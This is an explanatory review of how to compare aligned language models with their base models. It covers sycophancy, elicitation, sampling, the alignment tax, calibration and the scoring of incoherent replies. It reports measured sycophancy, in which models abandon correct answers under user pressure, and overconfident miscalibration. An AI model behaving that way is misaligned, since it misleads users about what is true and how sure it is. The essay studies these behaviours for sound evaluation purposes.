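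Studies of factual questions disagree even about whether tuning makes models more or less sycophantic. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions where both favored the right answer. Under social pressure, the base models gave up that answer 23.3% of the time and the tuned models 16.3%, although some small models became less robust with tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It tested five pairs of models with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that a wrong option is right, and four of the five base models hardly ever gave way. Llama 3.1's base model switched to the wrong answer in 11 cases and its tuned version in about 5,950.

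Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a partial explanation, based on 13 checkpoints from five families. They define a model's lead as

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(claimed answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives each option. The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces the lead, and the model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a claim produces a push of 2 in both models. A base model with a lead of 1.5 switches and an assistant with a lead of 6 doesn't, although the claim moved both equally. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead over the next-best option by roughly 2 to 20, so an assistant can switch less often than its base model without being any less influenced. De Marez and colleagues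 likewise traced the tuned models' advantage mainly to a larger lead.

The timing of the user's claim also matters. Yao and colleagues found that a claim placed before the question swayed every base model they tested, and that a professor's claim swayed them more than an unreliable stranger's. When the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did. Perez and colleagues put the user's opinion before the question, where base models do defer. Timing doesn't explain Gupta and colleagues' very low rates, because many of their cues also came before the question.

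A base model's habits may also influence the effects of later training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the base model's high-reward answers. That condition needn't always hold, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

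### Base models that have already seen assistants

Many recent base models already reflect some alignment work, though evaluators often treat them as showing the system before any was done. The exception in Gupta and colleagues' study was Qwen2.5, whose base model gave way more often than its assistant (5,580 cases against 3,680). They note that the developer had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, though they couldn't test whether this was the cause. The developer had also mixed instruction data into the pretraining of the previous generation, Qwen2. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Web pages collected since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can also contain chatbots' answers, including their refusals.

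Chatbot text in the training data can't fully explain why base models refuse requests. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before ChatGPT came out, and the LLaMA 1 base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas those of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 often read like a chat model's. Sentences such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" were common online long before chatbots wrote them.

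Some researchers now deliberately train for alignment during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web texts into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining data, which cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.9% to between 1% and 3%. Chan and colleagues' reply about blurred boundaries is weaker for such models, since their developers did select pretraining examples for good conduct. The fine-tuned model's improvement over its base model also leaves out whatever that selection achieved.

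Midtraining produces a second checkpoint that counts as a base model, so researchers have to choose which one to compare against. On the Perez items, SmolLM3 sided with the user 71% of the time before midtraining, 96% after it and 92% as a finished assistant. Compared with the checkpoint from before midtraining, the assistant is about 20 points more sycophantic, but compared with the midtrained checkpoint it is 4 points less so. In the test that challenged correct answers, the rates were 66%, 25% and 43%, in the same order. On that test the assistant is 23 points better than the earlier checkpoint and 18 points worse than the midtrained one. Either checkpoint is defensible, but researchers should name the one they used and state what is known about its data. Using an older model with cleaner data as the baseline wouldn't solve the problem, because it would come from a different pretraining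 run.

### Controlling for wording and answer order

A single fixed prompt isn't enough, because a base model's rate can vary so much with the prompt. *SyPS* (2026) measures whether a model's sycophancy stays stable when the same situation comes with different social cues. Across all the models that De Marez and colleagues tested, a false claim changed 17% of answers when it came from a very unsure user and 55% when it came from an expert. The tuned models' improvement over base models also varied. They gave way to a user's stated belief 9.1 percentage points less often than base models did, but to a bribe only 0.7 points less often. An evaluator should therefore publish the result for each wording as well as the average.

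The order of the options also matters, because a model may favor a letter regardless of what it stands for. Suppose the acceptable answer has a true lead of m over the misaligned one, and the model adds b to the lead of whichever option is labelled A. The measured lead is then m + b when the acceptable answer is at A and m − b when it is at B. If m is 0.5 and b is 2, the model appears aligned in one order, with a lead of 2.5, and misaligned in the other, with a lead of −1.5. The average of the two is the true lead, 0.5. De Marez and colleagues averaged over both positions for every item. Yao and colleagues rotated the options so that the correct answer fell on each letter equally often. Rotation needs fewer runs, but it balances the letter preference only across the whole test and leaves individual items distorted.

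*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends testing opposite user positions on questions of opinion. Suppose a model agrees with a claim 70% of the time, whoever is asking. It will match 70% of the users who support the claim and 30% of those who oppose it. If all the users in the test support the claim, the model looks sycophantic. If equal numbers support and oppose it, the model matches 50% of users overall, which correctly shows that the user's opinion has no effect.

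A base model may also favor an option simply because the prompt mentions it. Yao and colleagues measured this by adding a sentence that named an option, such as B, without recommending it. In the base models, this mention had about the same effect as a recommendation from a stranger who is almost always wrong, and a professor's recommendation had a somewhat larger effect. Without the neutral sentence for comparison, an evaluator would have counted much of this priming as deference.

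Worked examples can show a base model what form its answers should take, and they often raise its scores on tests of ability. Chan and colleagues warn that the model may merely copy surface features of the examples, such as how often each label appears. In an alignment test, the examples could also teach the behavior under study, since a prompt full of refusals makes another refusal more likely. In a separate experiment on their models' internal workings, Yang and colleagues used five examples that alternated between agreeing and disagreeing with the user, so that the base models would learn the format without being taught to favor either behavior.

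The chat format may also make the comparison unfair. Yao and colleagues tested every model with both the chat format and plain text, and found that the format neither created nor removed the sycophancy they measured. However, they had to exclude OLMo-2's base model from the test with a follow-up objection because it stopped answering with a letter. Evaluators should publish the share of unusable answers alongside the misalignment rate. If 70% of a base model's answers are unusable, the rate describes only the other 30%, which are probably the most like an assistant's.

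## How much of the gain disappears when the base model is prompted well?

A base model's score depends so much on its prompt that an evaluator can credit training with an improvement that a better prompt alone would have produced. Suppose a base model gives a misaligned answer on 20% of test items and the fine-tuned model on 12%. The evaluator then rewrites the base model's prompt to make clear where the answer should begin, and the base model's rate of misaligned answers falls to 14%. The better prompt alone achieves 6 points of the 8-point gain, and training accounts for the other 2.

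That split may be too hard on training, because the fine-tuned model might also do better with the new prompt. To find out, the evaluator has to test both models with both prompts:

| Prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Rewritten | 14% | 11% | 3 points |

With the rewritten prompt, the gain falls from 8 points to 3. The other 5 points came from weak elicitation of the base model. Elicitation means using prompts, worked examples and sampling to bring out what a model can do or tends to do. The clearest evidence of how much weak elicitation can inflate a gain comes from mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answers.

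### Seven papers on reasoning

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Some of the papers reported large gains from training that gave the model hardly any information, such as rewarding its answers at random. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for its starting model with the developer's official score or with another group's standardized evaluation. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores than they should have, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model.

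The first of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). In their main experiments, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with a lot of mathematics in its pretraining data, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They measured a starting accuracy of 49.4%, while Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same base model in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). The table shows each gain recalculated from the higher figure.

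| What the training rewarded | Accuracy after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Answers chosen at random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

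About half of the gain from rewarding correct answers survives, less than a third of the gain from random rewards does, and the gain from rewarding the format disappears. The last column could understate the surviving gains, since Hochlehnert and colleagues' settings might have raised the trained models' scores too. However, when Shao and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with three prompts that gave starting scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, accuracy after training was similar, so the prompt affected accuracy much more before training than after it. They trained each model with the prompt they later tested it with, so this doesn't quite show how one trained model would score under several prompts.

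Shao and colleagues got the low starting score using the default prompt from Qwen's own developers. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reported that the base model scored 68.8% when prompted with a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text, higher than with any of the existing prompts they tried. Measured from that score, the gain from random rewards is only 2 points. But other irrelevant text didn't always help, and nobody would have chosen this prompt in advance, so it is hard to say which score is the base model's real one.

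Random rewards can help, possibly because training strengthens a useful habit that the base model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. On average, 58% of its gain came from problems where it had switched from plain language to code. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without training by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%. Memorization may also have contributed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* warns that Qwen2.5 may have seen some benchmarks in pretraining, and finds that on newly generated arithmetic problems only accurate rewards raised performance above the base model's.

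Chandak and colleagues attributed the low starting scores to ordinary settings: answer formats, the programs that read the answers, temperature, limits on output length and a lack of worked examples. According to the summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes in *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the starting model in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* failed to follow the answer format, the one in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* had no worked examples, and three other papers used unsuitable temperatures. Some of these diagnoses are guesses, since Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and didn't run the models themselves. They concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model without worked examples to a base model with them, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat something as simple as adding a few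 examples to the prompt. The essay gives good reason to doubt the size of the gains, but measuring what remains requires a new test of both models under good settings.

### Testing the models again

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran such a test on a range of published models, including some trained from the same Qwen base models. They used one software setup, chose the temperature and related settings separately for each method, and repeated each test with three or ten random seeds. Three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, still 12 to 15 points above the base model after careful elicitation. Qwen's own assistant, made from the same base model, scored 82.9%.

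The results were worse for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which wasn't a base model because it had already learned from another model's written reasoning. Most methods gave no significant improvement. The OpenRS models were originally reported to gain 10–15% on several tests, but in the new evaluation they scored 84.1–85.1% on MATH-500, against 84.9% for their starting checkpoint. One model, DeepScaleR, improved clearly, for example from 28.7% to 37.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

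Weak elicitation and noisy evaluation both inflated the reported gains. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and changing the random seed could move scores by more than many of the claimed improvements. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different hardware moved them by up to 8. A paper could therefore report a gain based on one lucky run of the trained model and one unlucky run of the starting model, even if both were prompted well.

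An unequal number of attempts can also make the gain from training look larger. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that papers often give the trained model many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the base model gets one attempt or a handful. When they matched the attempts, prompts and test versions, several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared. They still consider reinforcement learning effective in subjects where a program can check the answers.

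### Right answers in the wrong place

Even with a good prompt, a base model may lose points because the scoring program doesn't find its answer. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B ends its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics ends with the letter B inside a box command, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting. Both answers are correct, but a program that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

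To measure the effect of answer format, Lyu scored the same stored answers twice, first with programs copied from public evaluation code and then with a program that accepts a stated answer in either place. The tests were multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, outside the mathematics that the training had rewarded. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a raw base model and its trained version, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, format accounted for 77% of the reported gain, close to the 82% from Lyu's program. Asking for the box in the prompt lowered the share only slightly, from 82% to 79%.

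How much of the gain comes from answer format depends on the models and the scoring program. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. For one 7-billion-parameter pair on a science test, four public programs scored the same 500 answers from each model. Two reported a gain of 30.6 points, one a gain of 1.0, and one a loss of 1.8.

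Lyu didn't study alignment tests, but many of them also extract a letter or look for stock refusal phrases, so they could have the same problem. Scoring the stored answers with a second program can expose it without new training or sampling.

### Better sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the prompt alone and changed how they drew answers from the base model. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer x, their method, power sampling, draws answers in proportion to

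p(x)^α

with α = 4, so likely answers become much more likely. Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it works on one token at a time and ignores how the answer will continue. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has a single continuation with a total probability of 0.4, or with B, which has two continuations with 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and begins with B 84% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and begins with A 61% of the time, which leads to the single most likely answer.

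Nobody can calculate p(x)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, based mainly on the probability the base model assigns to it. The program repeats this ten times per block and never uses the correct answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose trained version was made by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

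| Model and sampling | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, training appears to add 28.9 points. Lowering the base model's temperature achieves 19.4 of those points without training. Power sampling from the base model achieves 25.2, which leaves 3.7 for training alone. On HumanEval, the base model with power sampling does better than the trained model.

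Power sampling, though, generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The main comparison also leaves out the trained model with power sampling, which might have scored higher still. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about search methods in general: a base model can match a trained one if it has a larger budget, but this "is not a same-budget comparison". Karan and Du also tested Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which they call a base model although it is actually an assistant. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling alone raised it to 73.2%.

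Sharper sampling would probably not help as reliably on an alignment test as it does in mathematics, where a base model's most probable answers tend to be correct. If the model's most probable answer to a prompt is misaligned, power sampling will produce that answer more often.

### Prompting a base model into an assistant

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested how far prompting alone could align a base model. Their method, URIAL, puts the same system prompt and three worked examples before every question. The system prompt describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that avoids harmful content. In one example, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, suggests talking to someone trustworthy and warns against violence.

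"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tested models on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets and rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With the paper's short prompt, URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or surpassed the assistants made from them. These models are now old, but the result was important because it suggested that such a prompt could replace much of the post-training of the time.

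Lin and colleagues also found that a base model and the assistant tuned from it agree on most tokens, and agree even more later in the answer. This is good evidence that the assistant's factual knowledge came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the two models are equally safe. "Sorry" and "cannot" were among the tokens that changed most often, and a single token near the beginning can decide whether the model refuses. The method also gives the base model the assistant's answer up to each point, so once the assistant has begun to refuse, the base model only has to continue the refusal to agree with it.

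An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on assistants' answers without the questions. When the answers included refusals that explained a safety rule, the models learned to refuse unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on questions and answers together. Since no training example linked a refusal to a harmful question, the models must have learned from pretraining which requests the rule covered. An and colleagues report that the findings also hold for base models that only see such answers as examples in the prompt.

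In earlier work, labellers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so prompting didn't match training in every respect. A high average score on ordinary requests also doesn't show how a prompted model would behave in the rare cases that matter most for safety.

Direct tests of whether prompting matches training on honesty, or on resistance to pressure from a user, are hard to find even in the literature of 2025 and 2026. Results from mathematics and the large effect of prompts on refusal rates don't answer this question. A suitable test would prompt a base model to keep to correct answers, then present it and the assistant with the same false claims and repeated objections. This is a guess, but the prompted model might give way more easily because its instructions and the user's objections are both just text in its context.

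### Does it matter if no user would prompt the base model well?

A developer could reply that users talk to the deployed assistant, not to a base model with an ideal prompt. This reply has some merit. A long prompt takes up space in every conversation, anyone running an open model can delete it, and power sampling multiplies the compute needed for each answer. A comparison with an unprompted base model shows how much better the assistant behaves than the base model when nobody uses either method.

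The reply is also stronger for alignment than for reasoning. Chandak and colleagues rightly object to describing better use of the answer format as better reasoning, because the model may already have been able to solve those problems. But alignment training is largely meant to change what a model does by default. Training that makes an assistant refuse to help with burglaries without any special prompt is useful, even if the right prompt would have made the base model refuse too.

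Still, hardly anyone has to choose between an assistant and a base model with no prompt. A company deciding whether alignment training is worth the cost should compare the trained model with the best prompted base model it could deploy instead. The unprompted base model is also a poor guide to misuse, because a criminal who downloads it will look for a prompt that works. Comparing an assistant with its unprompted base model can support the claim that the assistant behaves better, but not the claim that only training could have produced the improvement.

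### What would equal effort mean?

Identical prompts don't always make a comparison between two models fair. The sentence about Python that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models depend on their chat format, whereas some base models may do better without one. Any single format may therefore put one of the two models at a disadvantage.

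An alternative is to equalize the effort that goes into finding a good prompt. The evaluator sets a budget, say 20 candidate prompts, 200 practice items and a fixed number of tokens per answer, and uses it to find the best settings for each model. The gain at that level of effort is

gain(E) = r_base(E) − r_tuned(E)

where r(E) is each model's misalignment rate with the best settings found within budget E. Calculating it for several budgets would show whether the gain shrinks as elicitation improves. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend part of this approach, which is to choose the temperature and related settings separately for each model.

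The final measurement needs items that weren't used to choose the prompt, because the best of many prompts usually looks better than it is. If 20 prompts all have a true misalignment rate of 14%, each measured rate on 200 items has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 9% by chance. An evaluator who searched for a prompt only for the base model and reported the lowest rate would make the fine-tuned model look worse by comparison than it is.

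Even with equal budgets, an evaluator has to decide which kinds of help to allow. Worked examples on harmless subjects mainly teach a base model to answer questions, so the result still reflects how it tends to respond to harmful questions. URIAL's example about torture also teaches it to refuse. A prompt with that example is a fair test of whether prompting could replace training, but a misleading measure of what the base model was like before anyone tried to align it, so the two questions need separate results.

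The evaluator must also decide which kind of prompt to search for. A developer choosing how to build an assistant wants the prompt that brings out each model's best behavior, while someone worried about misuse wants the one that brings out its worst. Fine-tuning could improve the best behavior only a little, because a good prompt already makes the base model behave well, but improve the worst behavior a lot, if the fine-tuned model keeps refusing when the prompt pushes it to comply. It could also improve the best behavior a lot and the worst only a little.

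## How do abilities lost in fine-tuning distort the comparison?

Alignment training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also leave the model unable to carry them out. Either change lowers most misalignment rates, so both register as improvement. A base model that can't follow a request may also look safe until training makes it competent. To interpret a gain over the base model, an evaluator therefore has to know what each model is able to do.

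### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability that a model loses through alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = Φ(base model) − Φ(fine-tuned model)

where Φ is a model's score on a suite of general tests. A positive tax is a loss, and a negative one means that training improved the score. Although the formula refers to a pretrained model, the experiments start from two assistants, so they measure the cost of further safety training. The table shows what happened to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on a set of 10,000 safety examples.

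| Test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| AdvGLUE (robustness to altered text) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 11.8 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 86.6 | 84.5 | 2.1 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 22.9 | 26.9 | −4.0 |

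The tax averages 6.3 points across the six tests, but that figure isn't representative of any of them. Averaged over MMLU and GPQA alone, the model's score rose slightly. Its SimpleQA score fell only slightly in points, but it had few correct answers to begin with and lost about 85% of them. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 99.9.

How much ability a model loses also depends on the training method. Sun and colleagues removed from each safety update the part that would, to a first approximation, change performance on a small set of general examples. With this method, the IFEval score ended at 57.7 instead of 43.3, and StrongReject still reached 94.5.

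### Erased or only suppressed?

A fine-tuned model that scores lower than its base model may still have the ability being tested but no longer use it under the test's prompt. An evaluator can check this by keeping the weights fixed and changing the elicitation, for example by adding worked examples or allowing more attempts. If the score recovers, training had only suppressed the ability. If it doesn't, the ability may be gone, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt, so erasure is much harder to establish than suppression.

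*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of suppression. The study compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama 3 70B base model solved 90.8% without worked examples and the tuned version solved about 58%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base model solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. The tuned model regained 33 points without any change to its weights, so it clearly hadn't lost the ability to solve the problems.

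The gap of 33 points between the two models is less trustworthy, because Munjal and colleagues sampled them differently. For the base models, they started one answer from each of the 20 most probable first tokens, so every answer began differently. For the tuned models, they used ordinary random sampling, which can produce nearly the same answer 20 times. Some of the base models' advantage may therefore come from the sampling method. They left a test with identical sampling to future work.

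The same caution applies to MedCalc, a test of more than 1,000 clinical calculations. When the prompt had no worked examples, the base model did better in six of the eight pairs. Llama 3 70B scored 51.7% before tuning and 44.9% after, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 scored 76.2% before and 70.1% after. The largest gaps were for two models with 3 billion parameters, but their base models are unrelated and yet have identical published scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

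Tuning helped in other cases. It raised DeepSeek V3.1's score on MedCalc by 2.8 points and Qwen3-8B's by 4.8. It also raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score on the MATH-500 competition problems from 29.0% to 67.2%. Qwen3-14B appeared to lose 10.8 points on MATH-500, but the loss was only 0.8 points with a different grading program.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Training can also make a model's answers less varied. One way to detect this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

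pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning and, unlike Munjal and colleagues, used the same prompt, temperature and answer length for both. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

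Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning on GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely but hadn't added new ones. Their experiments on programming and images showed similar curves, but those experiments started with models that had already undergone post-training.

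Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer an explanation and a partial remedy. The usual algorithm has a model attempt each problem several times and computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ (standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues therefore sampled 256 answers per problem to find those a model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, then continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle three times.

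Across five starting models, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the trained models failed in 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed in 38 cases where their starting models had succeeded. Only one of the five starting models, Qwen2.5-7B, is clearly a raw base model. On the AIME 2024 competition, its pass@256 was 40.0% before training, 26.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.2% after the curriculum, though a 13-point difference on this test is only four problems.

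The curriculum shows that training doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve relative to its starting checkpoint. But the new solutions may have come from the teacher, so this result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning alone. They had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves.

The formula for pass@k also applies to harmful answers. A model that gives dangerous instructions 1% of the time has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 128 attempts. An alignment test that samples one answer per item is a poor measure of the risk from a user who keeps trying, and it could miss much of the benefit if training has made rare harmful answers rarer.

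### Predicting what people do

Some abilities may suffer because alignment training favors a particular kind of answer. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. They correlated the probability each model gave to each possible decision with what the people did. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models got the same plain-text prompt, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the aligned model.

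The aligned models were better than their base models at predicting simpler choices. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games with a single round and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won 61 comparisons to 32 on the first round but lost 82 to 4 on later rounds. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training shifts a model's predictions towards fair or rational behavior. People behave roughly this way in simple choices, but they retaliate and bluff when a game has earlier rounds to react to.

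Shapira and colleagues argue that the aligned models haven't forgotten how people behave, since general forgetting would have hurt their predictions everywhere. That rules out a general loss of ability, but the models may still have lost the specific ability to predict repeated play. The elicitation test gives little support to the idea that this ability is only suppressed. When the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, the base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. A different prompt might bring the ability out, but the base models stayed far ahead with all ten prompts that produced usable results.

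### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_m ÷ N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points.

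*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. Without the chat format, tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but raised calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of error, bringing the total from about 6 points to 22. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports worse calibration after tuning in all seven of its pairs on a harder version of the test, although accuracy rose in some and fell in others. Gemma 3 12B's calibration error, for example, rose from 2 points to 53.

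Those figures come from the probabilities a model gives the answer options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each option as a percentage. The base models did badly, with an average error of 39 points, and the tuned models in chat format did worse, at 61. Tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Presenting the same answer as the user's reduced the error by 18 points on average, so the prompt accounts for some of the loss.

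A related measure scores how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found scores on trivia questions of 87.5 for the old Llama 2 7B base model and 79.2 for its chat version. Spreading the same number of samples over six wordings of each question hardly changed the base model's score but raised the chat model's to 83.6, so better elicitation again recovered some of the lost ability.

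Calibration may be lost partly because developers seldom reward it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. Poor calibration is also an alignment problem, because an assistant that sounds certain when it is wrong misleads its users. An evaluator who compares only accuracy would miss this harm and would record all six tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested as more truthful than their base models.

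### When inability looks like safety

The most direct distortion occurs when a model's answers stop making sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some of the training data consisted of questions with one-letter or one-word answers, and some models then answered unsafe requests the same way. One Llama model replied "FALSE" to a user who asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder.

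Llama Guard tended to mark replies such as "FALSE" as unsafe, which inflated some of the results. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the measured harmfulness of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. A judge that checked only whether the reply helped the user would have made the opposite mistake and counted "FALSE" as good behavior.

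To see how much depends on these replies, suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning and sorts the answers into three groups:

| | Harmful | Safe | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 200 | 700 | 100 |
| After fine-tuning | 120 | 480 | 400 |

The measured gain depends on what the evaluator does with the incoherent answers:

| Incoherent answers | Rate before | Rate after | Gain |
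|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0 points |
| Left out | 22.2% | 20.0% | 2.2 points |
| Counted as harmful | 30.0% | 52.0% | −22.0 points |

The usual calculation shows a gain of 8 points. But the model also gives fewer safe answers than before, and the share of harmful answers among its coherent ones has hardly changed.

A weak base model can reverse the error. Suppose it gives 100 harmful answers, 300 safe ones and 600 incoherent ones, while the assistant fine-tuned from it gives 120 harmful, 860 safe and 20 incoherent. If incoherent answers count as safe, the misalignment rate rises from 10% to 12%, so fine-tuning seems to have made the model slightly less aligned. But among coherent answers, the rate falls from 25% to 12%.

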